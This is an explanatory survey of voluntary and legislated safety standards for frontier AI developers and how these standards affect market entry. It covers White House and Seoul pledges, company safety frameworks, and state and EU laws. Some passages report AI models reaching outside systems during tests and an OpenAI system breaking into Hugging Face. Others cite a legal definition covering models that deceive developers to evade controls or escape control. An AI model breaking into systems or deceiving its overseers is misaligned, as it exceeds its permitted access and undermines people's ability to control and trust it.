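# Voluntary and legislated safety standards for frontier AI developers and their effects on market entry

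## Frontier AI developers, safety standards and market entry

A frontier AI developer is a firm that trains one or more of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. These models help people write software and do research, but they might also help someone build a biological weapon or break into a power company's computers. Developers therefore follow safety standards, which are rules about which dangers to test for and how to respond to any they find. Some of these standards are voluntary, and others are required by law. Meeting them takes staff, money and time, and an expense that a large company hardly notices can keep a small one out of the market. Standards can also help new firms enter, since a little-known firm may win customers more easily if it can show that it meets a recognised standard. Nobody has good measurements yet of the net effect in frontier AI, because the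 laws are recent and apply to few firms.

### Frontier models and their developers

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) gave an early policy definition of frontier models as highly capable foundation models that could have capabilities dangerous enough to pose severe risks to public safety. The definition covers models that could be dangerous, as well as those known to be, because a developer has to begin testing before it knows whether a model is dangerous. Developers train foundation models on broad data and can adapt them to many tasks, so the definition excludes narrow systems, such as a program that only designs toxic molecules. Anderljung and colleagues conceded that the definition was too imprecise for a statute, and suggested that regulators might begin with models trained using a very large amount of computation.

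In ordinary use, a frontier model is a general-purpose model among the most capable of its time. In law, it is usually a model whose training took more than a set number of arithmetic operations, called a compute threshold, which in the United States is commonly 10^26. Because the threshold is fixed while the best models keep improving, the legal definition increasingly includes models that are no longer among the most capable. The research group Epoch AI estimates that the first model to pass 10^26 was xAI's Grok 3 in February 2025. Extrapolating the trend gives around 30 such models by the start of 2027 and over 200 by the start of 2030, many of them well behind the best. A developer that is still catching up can therefore train a "frontier model" in the legal sense, although most duties under American laws apply only to developers with large revenues.

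OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Anthropic and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) held the most computing power among AI developers at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. OpenAI may have been narrowly ahead of Google DeepMind, but the uncertainty on both estimates is wide. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* reports that these five companies and the chipmaker Nvidia signed a White House safety pact in September 2026. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of AI rules by the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation has agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Microsoft to evaluate models before release. It lists no such agreement with Meta.

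The field beyond these firms is larger and more international. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) counts 95 notable models released in 2025, 87 of them from industry alone. OpenAI released 19, Google 12 and the Chinese company Alibaba 11. Other Chinese developers on the list include DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai, MiniMax and ByteDance. Epoch AI's staff choose the "notable" models by hand, so the count is a rough and incomplete guide to who is active.

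### What a frontier model costs

The cost of developing a frontier model depends heavily on which expenses one includes. The narrowest figure covers only the final training run, which produces the model a company releases. Epoch AI estimates that this run cost about $490 million for Grok 4, a 2025 model. It multiplied the hours of chip time by a rental price of roughly $2 an hour, and got the same median by adding the hardware's depreciation to the electricity bill.

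In *The price of the frontier*, Poleg charts Epoch AI's data up to July 2026 and estimates that the cost of the top AI models has risen roughly tenfold since GPT-4 in 2023. An older Epoch AI study of 45 frontier models found that costs grew by a factor of 2.4 a year, which would have produced roughly an eighteenfold rise over the same period. Growth may have slowed, but missing data could also explain the gap, as Stanford HAI notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose basic facts about several of their most resource-intensive models.

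A firm needs far more money to develop a model than the final training run costs. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, and that under a tenth of it went on the final training runs of models it released. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data and models that were never released.

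The broadest figure is a developer's total spending on computing. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. This overstates the cost of developing a model, because it includes running models for paying customers, but it is a fair indication of the scale at which an established developer operates. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic has committed to spending about $895 billion in future years, mostly on computing and infrastructure.

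Access to computing power may be an obstacle to entry, as well as money. Anthropic rents much of its computing power from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which also compete with it, and its share prospectus warns investors that these suppliers could put their own needs first (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). A newcomer would presumably face the same problem with less bargaining power. Entry at the frontier was therefore already very hard before anyone wrote a safety law, so a small number of entrants is weak evidence that safety laws keep developers out.

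### From company policy to statute

Safety standards differ in legal force. A company's own policy has the least, and is usually a published safety framework that sets out which severe risks the developer tests for and what it does when it finds them. Next is a voluntary code, a joint set of safety promises that a developer may join or leave without legal penalty. A statutory standard has the most force because it is a safety duty set by law, which binds every firm in scope and carries penalties. Co-regulation falls between voluntary codes and statutory standards. The law sets a duty, and a voluntary code serves as a recognised way to meet it. The EU uses this arrangement for general-purpose AI models, and a developer that declines to sign the EU's code must show by other means that it complies with the AI Act.

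| Standard | Who writes the rule | Who must follow it | Who checks | What a breach costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company policy | The developer | The developer, until it changes the policy | Its own staff and any outsiders it invites | Reputation |
| Joint pledge | Developers, often with a government | The firms that sign | The signatories, or reviewers they appoint | Reputation and political goodwill |
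| Co-regulation | Legislators set the duty; experts draft the code with developers' input | Every firm in scope owes the duty; only signatories follow the code | A public regulator | Fines for failing the duty, none for leaving the code |
| Statute | Legislators | Every firm in scope | A public authority, in some laws with an outside auditor | Legal penalties |

A voluntary standard can be stricter than a binding one. Duball describes independent audits as a central element of the voluntary White House pact. California's binding frontier AI law, S.B. 53, leaves outside audits optional, on CSIS's reading, and requires developers only to disclose whether they used one. Illinois, by contrast, has made outside evaluation compulsory. A firm deciding whether to enter the market would care at least as much about the work a rule involves as about its legal status.

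Voluntary and legislated standards also overlap. CSIS compared nine sets of rules, including six state bills, the safety chapter of the EU's code and a pledge that developers made in Seoul in 2024. Four duties recur across them: to have a safety framework, to publish at least part of it, to assess a model's risks and to reduce them. The states that have legislated largely turned existing industry practice into law, so it is likely that developers with a framework already in place had little to add, while newcomers have to build one from nothing. CSIS did not measure that difference.

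Anderljung and colleagues called self-regulation an important first step, but doubted that it would protect the public unless some authority could identify and punish firms that broke the rules. One option they considered was licensing, which would require a developer to get official permission to deploy a model, or even to train it. OpenAI publicly argued for licences in 2023. Licensing would affect market entry more obviously than any other kind of statute, since a firm without a licence cannot start. Neither California nor New York has adopted it. Staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft contributed to the paper, though the paper also warns against overregulation that would stifle innovation.

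### Three kinds of entry

Market entry means a firm begins to supply AI models or, more loosely, products that run on them. It takes three forms, and a rule can affect one without affecting the others.

Entry at the frontier means training a model that competes with the best, and it is rare. xAI, which had unusually rich backers, was founded in 2023 and trained the first known model above 10^26 operations within about two years.

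Entry behind the frontier is far cheaper than entry at it. Denain and Wu found that, over twelve-month periods between mid-2024 and late 2025, MiniMax spent $141 million on computing for research and development and Z.ai spent $216 million. OpenAI spent more than twenty times as much as either in 2024. Followers can save money by learning from the leaders' publications or by training on the output of the leaders' models. Anthropic, a competitor, says that MiniMax extracted over 13 million exchanges from its model Claude for that purpose. If followers skip experiments by learning from the leaders, final training runs should take up a larger share of their computing budgets than of the leaders'. MiniMax fits this prediction but Z.ai does not, and Denain and Wu decline to conclude much from three companies.

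Many of these followers release open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts the best open-weight model six to seven months behind the best closed models in cybersecurity skills. The commercial gap is wider, with China's six leading AI firms together earning about a tenth of the AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic combined, according to Epoch AI.

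Fixed compliance costs, which do not grow with the size of the firm, could also matter most for this group. A hypothetical cost of $10 million a year would equal 0.2% of what OpenAI spent on research computing in 2024 and about 7% of what MiniMax spent.

The last form of entry is building on another firm's model instead of training a large one. The entrant sends requests to a developer's servers through a programming interface, or adapts an open-weight model. By Stanford HAI's count, developers offered 45 of the 95 notable models of 2025 through such interfaces. Both S.B. 53 and New York's RAISE Act place duties only on model developers, so these laws affect a firm that only builds on a model indirectly, through the price it pays or the models it can get. According to CSIS, the US government barred non-US citizens from using Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models in June 2026. An access restriction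 like this can directly stop a foreign company from building on those models, but it doesn't stop the company from training its own and might give it a reason to do so.

### What counts as a barrier to entry

Economists disagree about what a barrier to entry is, and two definitions have shaped most of the debate. In 1956, Joe Bain defined a barrier as anything that lets established firms earn high profits in the long run without attracting entrants. In 1968, George Stigler proposed a narrower definition, limited to costs that entrants must bear and incumbents did not.

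Suppose a law requires every frontier developer to spend $20 million a year on testing and audits. An incumbent that earns $500 million a year before this expense keeps $480 million. A newcomer that expected to earn $15 million before the expense would lose $5 million, so it stays out. The law is a barrier to entry under Bain's definition, because the incumbent keeps its profits without attracting a rival, but not under Stigler's, because both firms bear the same cost. If the law exempted models already on sale, only the newcomer would pay, and the law would be a barrier under both definitions.

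How one reads the figures above depends on the definition of a barrier to entry. The cost of a frontier training run can be a barrier under Bain's definition but not under Stigler's, because OpenAI and Anthropic pay it too. Safety duties are harder to classify. Today's leaders pay for compliance out of billions in revenue, but they did not have to when they were small, because the laws did not yet exist. Whether compliance is a cost that "incumbents did not bear" depends on whether one compares the firms today or at the same stage of growth. Bain's definition is also hard to apply, because it depends on long-run profits, which are hard to observe in so young an industry. Nolan reports that Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter of 2026 and an operating loss of $567 million in the third.

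A barrier under either definition is not necessarily bad. A rule that keeps out firms that cannot test their models for dangerous capabilities may be working as its drafters intended.

### Key dates

In July 2023 seven American companies made voluntary safety commitments to the White House. President Biden issued an executive order on AI that October, and Britain hosted the first AI Safety Summit in November. Developers agreed to the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments in May 2024, and the EU enacted its AI Act that June. In September 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed S.B. 1047, a stricter bill that would also have placed duties on computing providers and auditors. The EU published its code of practice for general-purpose models in July 2025, Newsom signed S.B. 53 that September, and New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December. Illinois approved S.B.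 315 in 2026. A federal executive order in June 2026 set up a voluntary scheme to give the government access to models before release. On 29 September President Trump and the heads of leading AI companies agreed to the White House pact, which *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026) calls a voluntary "accord".

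## How voluntary safety codes work and how well developers keep them

Developers can leave a voluntary code without legal penalty, so the code will change what they do only if its promises are clear enough for a breach to be identified and a breach would harm the developer. The codes that frontier developers have signed since 2023 are mostly weak on both points. Signatories have kept some promises and loosened others, often without announcing it. The codes also seem to do little to keep new firms out, because a newcomer can sign late, promise little or not sign at all.

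### Who wrote the promises and what they cover

The White House negotiated the first major code in July 2023 with Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The Washington think tank CNAS (2023) observed that these seven included most of the firms then able to build a frontier model. Eight more firms signed that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The signatories made eight commitments: to attack their own models to find dangerous weaknesses (red-teaming), share information about risks, guard their model weights (the trained parameters), reward outsiders who reported flaws, label AI-generated sound and images, report publicly on what their models could do, study risks to society, and apply AI to problems such as climate change and cancer.

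The scope of these promises mattered for smaller firms. In the July text, given in Digital Watch's *Voluntary commitments from leading artificial intelligence companies to manage the risks*, promises about particular models applied only to models more powerful than GPT-4 and every other model then released. A firm that was still catching up could sign without those promises applying to any of its models. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports that the September text covered any model more powerful than the signatory's own best, so it also applied to firms behind the leaders.

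At the Seoul summit in May 2024, developers made a narrower and firmer promise. Each would publish a safety framework, decide in advance what level of risk was intolerable, and explain what it would do if a model reached that level. In the extreme case, it would not develop or deploy the model. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a study of British AI policy, traces the idea to frameworks that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already adopted. The frameworks of three incumbents thus became the template for other developers, although each signatory could still set its own thresholds.

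A typical framework is a set of if-then rules. If tests show that a model could help a novice make a biological weapon, for example, the developer adds safeguards such as filters on the model's answers or tighter security around its weights. If the developer cannot make the safeguards strong enough, it is supposed to pause.

Sixteen companies signed at Seoul, and the total later rose to twenty. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reports that eight of the twenty had not published a framework by November 2025. The eight include all three Chinese signatories: MiniMax, Zhipu (now Z.ai) and 01.ai. Failing to publish is the clearest breach of any of these codes, since anyone can check whether a document exists. The companies faced no penalty for it, and MiniMax and Z.ai went on supplying models.

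### Testing and review by the US government

A government can also test models itself if developers agree. By the end of 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic had signed memoranda with the US AI Safety Institute that gave its staff direct access to their models. The Trump administration later restructured the institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which now has agreements with five developers. These agreements add outside testing, which most voluntary codes lack, but each developer decides whether to sign one.

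In June 2026 President Trump added a wider review through Executive Order 14409. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *How AI's Soft Law Sandcastles Can Become Hard Law Skyscrapers*, a developer may submit an unreleased frontier model to the government up to 30 days before giving trusted partners access, and officials then assess its capabilities and risks. The order rules out any mandatory licence or permit for developing AI, so the government cannot use this review to keep newcomers out of the market.

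The review may not cover many of the cheaper models. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) cites three unnamed people familiar with the plan who said it would exempt open-source and open-weight models. The White House had not published the framework as of August 2026, so the final terms may differ. It had gone over the framework with staff from top technology companies, but smaller firms complained that they had not seen it.

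If the exemption stands, it spares many followers a wait of up to a month. The benefit is small because any developer can already decline the review. The exemption might even hurt open-weight developers if customers came to treat a government review as a mark of quality, because those developers couldn't get one.

### The Joint Commitment of September 2026

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House pact of 29 September 2026, the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. The pact is 308 words long, according to *In Silicon Valley, AI founders Cheer Trump AI Self-Regulation* (2026), an Associated Press story published by Broadband Breakfast. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, calls it the White House Accord on Super Intelligence and describes its four layers of control.

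A company that trains and deploys frontier models should monitor their capabilities and alignment (roughly, whether they behave as intended) and make sure the models do not hack into other systems. An internal team and an independent outsider should each check that these controls work. An independent board committee should receive all the reports and see that the company fixes any problems. The promise about hacking came after Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI disclosed that their models had reached outside systems during tests.

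The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. They accepted that it might eventually make sense to turn the measures into law, but committed to them regardless. Duball reports that nobody announced an enforcement mechanism, and that Trump called the pact "morally binding". Trump also plans a ten-person board to oversee AI safety, according to the AI-generated summary at the top of The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). The summary does not mention any power to inspect companies, though such a power would change the pact considerably.

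Reactions to the pact were mixed. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026), written for the libertarian Cato Institute, calls it "in many ways a positive step" that leaves other questions unanswered. David Robinson, who had recently resigned from OpenAI's safety team, told the Associated Press that it was "no substitute for hard law". At events in San Francisco the following week, founders and investors welcomed the government's hands-off approach and expected it to raise profits for companies building AI-powered defence and security systems. They have an interest in light rules, but their reaction suggests they did not see the pact as a barrier to their own businesses.

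An outside auditor and an independent board committee would be a heavier burden for a start-up than for Google. But only six firms have signed, and all can afford both. The cost would affect market entry if large customers began to demand the same arrangements from every supplier, or if legislators wrote them into law.

### Pressures that remain when the law is silent

A developer may keep its safety commitments even without penalties, because breaking them would hurt its business. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, suggest that a company known for safety may attract customers, partners and skilled staff more easily, and may suffer less reputational damage after an accident. Their argument is plausible, but they did not measure these effects.

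Investors and courts also put some pressure on developers. Duball notes that Anthropic's share prospectus warns of "significant and unpredictable legal claims" over its products. OpenAI faces a class action after one of its systems broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The plaintiffs argue that the system's autonomy does not excuse OpenAI. Lawsuits like this rest on existing law, so a developer can be sued even if it has signed no safety pledge.

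A public promise can also create a legal risk. The US Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive consumers, and breaking a specific published promise may count as deception. This is harder to prove when the promise is vague. Duball observed that Trump left the Federal Trade Commission out when he listed the agencies that would deal with misuse of frontier models.

The government is also a large customer. A research director at the data firm PitchBook said at one of the San Francisco events that $13.5 billion of US defence spending would go to autonomous systems and AI. Officials could make safety a condition of those contracts, which would give developers that wanted the work a strong reason to comply.

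The threat of federal legislation was probably stronger in 2023 than it is now. AGORA's archive record *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) shows that when the White House announced the first pledges, it also said it planned to issue an executive order and pursue bipartisan legislation. The companies said their promises would last until regulation covered substantially the same issues. In 2026, by Duball's account, Trump still opposes federal legislation and Congress is at an impasse, so the more credible threat comes from the states.

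Most of these pressures affect prominent firms more. An unknown start-up has less reputation to lose, and fewer people read its safety policy. Voluntary codes may therefore constrain incumbents more than entrants, whereas a fixed compliance cost is a greater burden for entrants.

### Did the White House signatories keep their promises?

Wang and colleagues made the most detailed attempt to find out. They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company had an insider threat programme, and looked for evidence in documents that the 16 signatories had published by the end of 2024. Two of the researchers independently scored every company on every indicator. They agreed on about 76% of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion.

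The average company satisfied 53% of the indicators. The seven original signatories averaged 69.0%, the eight that joined in September 2023 averaged 44.6%, and Apple scored 13.3%. OpenAI came first with 83.3%, followed by Anthropic with 80.0%. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety body, averaged 74.4%, against 40.7% for everyone else. Early signing and Forum membership overlap almost entirely, because the first seven signatories were the six Forum members plus Inflection, which scored 36.7%. Company size does not explain the ranking, since Apple came last.

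Companies did best where a promise was easy or profitable to keep. All 16 reported their models' capabilities, which also helps to market the models. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government, and most companies scored zero on the security of model weights. The paper gives the average score for weight security as 17% in one place, with Palantir at zero, and 22.9% in another, with Palantir at full marks.

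Signatories averaged highest on labelling AI-generated sound and images, at 92%, but this figure is misleading. Half of them made no models that produce sound or images, and Wang and colleagues gave those firms full credit. This added four of the 30 points, or about 13 percentage points, to each of those firms' scores.

The scores also depend on what a company chooses to publish. Only one of the eight commitments was to report publicly, so a company could have kept the others without publishing any evidence of it. Security teams in particular have good reasons to keep their methods secret. A small firm may also score badly because it has nobody to write reports.

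Wang and colleagues also had no earlier scores to compare with. OpenAI and Anthropic may have done well because they signed, or signed because they already did most of what the pledge required. Wang and colleagues lean towards the second explanation for the first group as a whole, because they suspect its business practices were a better fit for the commitments. The scores are therefore decent evidence of how much the signatories had publicly done by 2024, but very weak evidence that the pledge made them do it.

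### How much the safety frameworks promise

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the frameworks of twelve developers on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%. Anthropic scored highest at 34% and the Canadian developer Cohere lowest at 8%. A framework that matched the best score on every criterion would reach 54%, so no developer has adopted all of the strongest commitments already made in the industry.

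All twelve developers scored zero on whether they promise to let outside evaluators write their reports without interference. Most used phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate" for serious steps such as pausing development. Promises worded this way are hard to break, so it is also hard to show that a developer has broken one.

The study's standard is demanding and draws on industries that have had decades to develop their methods. It comes from an earlier proposal led by Siméon Campos, who also co-authored the study. The study measures what developers wrote, and they may do more or less than that. Still, the scores show how much the Seoul pledge left to developers' discretion. Cohere and Anthropic both count as having published a framework, although Anthropic's scored four times as high. A newcomer could meet the pledge with a short, vague document at little cost.

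Some of the strongest promises came from firms behind the frontier. On 16 of the 65 criteria, the best score belonged to a company other than Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI or Meta. G42, from the United Arab Emirates, scored highest on outside audits, with a promise to have one every year. Stelling and colleagues suggest that the frontier firms could learn from these companies, or that firms with weaker models may find it easy to make promises they don't expect to have to carry out.

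These scores also provide a baseline for the Joint Commitment. None of its six signatories scored above 25% on internal audit, and OpenAI, Meta and Nvidia scored zero. Only OpenAI scored above 25% for having a board committee that oversees risk. If the signatories keep the commitments they made in September 2026, their later scores on these points should be much higher.

### Documented cases of weakened commitments

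A developer can change its own framework at any time. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) traced 710 commitments through twelve revisions by seven developers. Of the material changes to existing commitments, 75% weakened the commitment, removed it or moved it to another document. Counting the 173 new commitments as changes too, just under half of all changes were weakenings, so developers were adding commitments as well as weakening them. The count gives every material change equal weight, whether it is a minor edit or the loss of a central promise.

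Zhu also checked whether a reader could learn of each change from the developer's own account of the revision. Developers did not identify 64% of the changes on a strict reading, or 30% on a lenient reading that accepts a general remark about the type of commitment involved. They left out weakenings more often (70% on the strict reading) than strengthenings (52%).

The table gives four examples that Zhu or Stelling and colleagues documented.

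| Developer and revision | Earlier promise | Later version | The developer's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| xAI, February to August 2025 | Outside experts would test its safeguards | xAI "may" show outside experts unredacted documents | None |
| Google DeepMind, version 2.0 to 3.0 | A threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, for example to twice the 2020–2024 rate | The same threshold, measured against "historical rates" | It had "sharpened" its capability levels |
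| OpenAI, beta to version 2 | Continued access for outside researchers and governments | Outside evaluation at OpenAI's discretion | Not among the twelve changes it listed |
| Anthropic, version 2.2 to 3.0 | To pause by itself if safeguards fell short | No promise to pause unilaterally | A long public justification |

Stelling and colleagues point out that developers may not have loosened their practices when they loosened the text, and that some of the original promises may have been poorly designed. Zhu draws no conclusion about motives. Zhu's method is also limited because Anthropic's Claude models did the first round of coding and the reliability checks, and no human other than Zhu coded the changes independently. Different Claude models agreed well on which changes mattered, but much less well on whether a developer had fully or only partly announced them. The finding that most revised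 promises became weaker is therefore more reliable than the exact share reported as unannounced.

### Safeguards that depend on rivals

Williams and colleagues found that six of the thirteen frameworks published by October 2025 explicitly or implicitly allow a developer to relax its safeguards when a competitor has weaker ones. The six are those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. OpenAI's provision is among the clearest. If another developer releases a model with dangerous capabilities and without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements, provided this does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. OpenAI promises to announce the change and to remain more protective than the other developer.

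The reasoning concerns marginal risk, the risk that one model adds to what already exists. Suppose a rival's model already helps users plan cyberattacks on request. A second developer whose strict safeguards block such requests loses some customers and revenue but protects hardly anyone, because attackers can use the rival's model.

Williams and colleagues doubt that a developer could know when it is in this position. It would have to measure a rival's capabilities from outside, when it struggles to measure its own, and judge safeguards that the rival may keep secret. Even if it got both right, the total risk could rise. Some harms, such as damage to users' mental health, grow with the number of people who use an unsafe model. An attacker might also combine two models with different strengths. And if every developer accepts a small increase in risk because the others have done so, the increases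 add up.

Some of the clauses are more explicit than others, and researchers date Google DeepMind's differently, apparently because they are describing two different provisions. Williams and colleagues date it to February 2025, when the company wrote that its adoption of safety protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. Stelling and colleagues date it to version 3.0 in September 2025, which allows the company to weigh its added risk relative to competitors when deciding on deployment.

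The clauses shrink the advantage a newcomer would normally gain over careful incumbents by skipping safeguards to save money, because the incumbents can then relax their own. As a result, the least careful firm with a capable enough model influences the standard for the others. A voluntary code with this kind of clause will not shut newcomers out, but its protection weakens as less careful firms catch up.

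### Responsible Care in the chemical industry

Frontier AI codes are too new and have too few signatories for a good test of whether joining one changes a firm's behaviour. Responsible Care, a code for the American chemical industry, allowed a better test. The industry's main trade association set it up after a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984. Members promised to improve their environmental and safety practices, but the association had no explicit sanctions for those that did not.

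Andrew King and Michael Lenox studied the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). They compared how fast members and non-members improved, using the toxic emissions figures that American factories must report to the government, adjusted for each plant's size and industry. Members did not improve faster, and some evidence suggested they improved more slowly. King and Lenox concluded that without explicit sanctions, some firms will join a code for the reputation it brings and do little to meet its standards.

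The lesson only partly applies to AI. Responsible Care had many members, and the public could hardly tell most of them apart, whereas journalists and researchers watch each frontier developer closely, which should make free-riding harder. But chemical plants report their emissions, and there is no comparable public measure of how safely a developer trains its models. A code like Responsible Care is of limited use to a careful newcomer, because joining does not distinguish the newcomer from careless members.

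### The case for voluntary codes

The best argument for voluntary codes is that they can be adopted and changed quickly. The White House had promises from most of the leading developers in July 2023, a year before the EU enacted its AI Act. Robinson wants binding law but says the time between model generations is now "measured in weeks". Unlike a legislature, a company can rewrite a testing rule that often.

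Developers also know things that regulators don't, because they run the tests and see the failures first. The Federation of American Scientists notes that firms which help to write a rule have less reason to fight it. Under voluntary codes, firms can try different methods before one becomes compulsory. Wang and colleagues add that an international company can follow a single voluntary approach across countries with different legal systems. Stelling and colleagues accept that loose wording may suit a framework meant to help a company learn, even though it makes the framework a poor tool for holding the company to account.

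These advantages have drawbacks. The firms that help write a code have expertise, but they are usually already at the frontier and so have an interest in the result. Easy revision also lets developers weaken commitments as well as strengthen them. Google DeepMind dropped its numerical benchmark for AI-accelerated research in version 3.0 of its framework. In the next revision, by Zhu's count, it strengthened ten commitments, weakened six and added eleven.

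## What changes when safety duties are written into law

California, New York and Illinois have each passed a safety law for frontier developers, and the EU covers the same companies through its AI Act. These laws also bind developers that never signed a voluntary code. Much of their content resembles commitments that leading developers had already made. The main additions are deadlines, penalties for making false statements or failing to follow one's own safety framework, and, in Illinois, a compulsory audit.

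To see how the laws differ, suppose a company with $2 billion in annual revenue trains a model using 3 × 10^26 operations and releases it in March 2028, when every duty already enacted will be in effect. The model exceeds the 10^26 threshold in all three state laws, and the company exceeds the $500 million revenue threshold for a "large" frontier developer, so it must meet the full set of duties.

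### California's S.B. 53

S.B. 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires each company it covers to write, publish and follow a safety framework on ten topics (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The topics include how the company decides that a model has dangerous capabilities, which safeguards it then applies, how it uses outside evaluators, how it protects unreleased model weights, and how it manages the risks of using a model internally.

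The framework must address catastrophic risks, which the law defines as foreseeable and material risks that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only incidents in which the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes the control of its developer or user.

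The company must publish a transparency report by the day it releases the model, with basic facts such as the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them. A large developer must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and how far outside evaluators took part. Many developers already publish a "system card" with each new model, and a card that contains this information meets the requirement.

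Other duties continue after release. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, the company must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the risks from its internal use of its models. It must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if the incident threatens imminent death or serious injury. It must also review its framework every year and, within 30 days of making a material change, publish the new version and a justification.

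The law leaves the content of the framework largely to the developer. It sets no capability thresholds, names no safeguards, and requires no approval before a model is released. In its analysis, the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee called the bill a "very light-touch approach" built on transparency. But a developer that violates its own framework now breaks the law, so it has a reason to promise little. Vague phrases such as "may consider", which Stelling and colleagues found in the voluntary frameworks, are now also useful as legal protection.

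The definition of a critical safety incident is narrow too. Theft of model weights and loss of control count only if they result in death or bodily injury. A model's deception of its developer to get around controls can count without injuring anyone, but only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The 2026 cases in which AI models reached external systems during tests would probably not be reportable unless they involved injury, catastrophic damage or this kind of deception.

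### New York's RAISE Act

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version the legislature first passed set maximum penalties of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for each later one, but an amendment cut both to a tenth, or $1 million and $3 million (Morrison Foerster, *New York Amends the RAISE Act*). Governor Hochul signed the amendment on 27 March 2026 (Wiley, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*).

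Gluck (2026) observes in *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* that the amendment to New York's law brought it closer to California's but left some differences that could affect compliance. A company that already complies in California could reuse most of its paperwork. The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* lists the same ten topics for the framework as California's law, though the company must describe "in detail" how it handles them. The company has only 72 hours to report an incident, counted from when it has enough facts to reasonably believe one has occurred.

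New York also requires large developers to register. A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state until it has filed a disclosure statement naming its main owners and contacts and paid its share of the cost of administering the law. It must renew the statement at least every two years, and the penalty for a missing or false statement is $1,000 a day. The requirement resembles a licence, but the law sets no safety test that a developer must pass.

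A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services will run the scheme. It can write rules and may add reporting requirements, such as making developers send it their frameworks. Californian officials can only recommend changes to the main definitions in their state's law. A firm planning to enter the market can therefore predict its duties more easily in California than in New York.

### Illinois's S.B. 315

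Illinois went furthest of the three states. The governor signed its law on 6 July 2026, and Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes it as the first state law to require independent audits of frontier developers. A large developer must file a disclosure statement from 1 January 2027, and the duty to publish a framework begins on 1 January 2028. The sections on incident reports and whistleblowers have no start date of their own, so they take effect with the Act.

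The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires the company in the example to hire an outside auditor every year. This duty also begins on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a firm first qualifies as a large frontier developer, whichever is later. The auditor must have experience working with experts in frontier model safety. Neither the company nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the result.

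The auditor can see unredacted documents, although the company may require the auditor to read them on its premises or take no copies. The audit report covers whether the company has substantially complied, where it fell short and how good its internal controls are. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

The auditor checks whether the company complied with the law's framework and reporting duties, and does not have to judge whether the framework would prevent a catastrophe. A company could therefore pass by following a weak framework. The auditor could still catch a company that describes safeguards it doesn't use, which would be hard for an outsider to detect from the published documents.

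Illinois also protects employees who report dangers. Its law and California's S.B. 53 both require an anonymous reporting channel, with the same monthly updates and quarterly reports to directors, although the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine presents the Illinois channel as stronger in *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). New York's law has no whistleblower provisions. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, California lets covered employees sue over retaliation, whereas the Illinois and New York laws expressly create no right for private parties to sue over violations.

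### The EU's AI Act and its code of practice

The EU's AI Act sets a threshold ten times lower than the American one, presuming that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model reaching that level or of learning that it will. For the company in the example, this duty would arise well before release.

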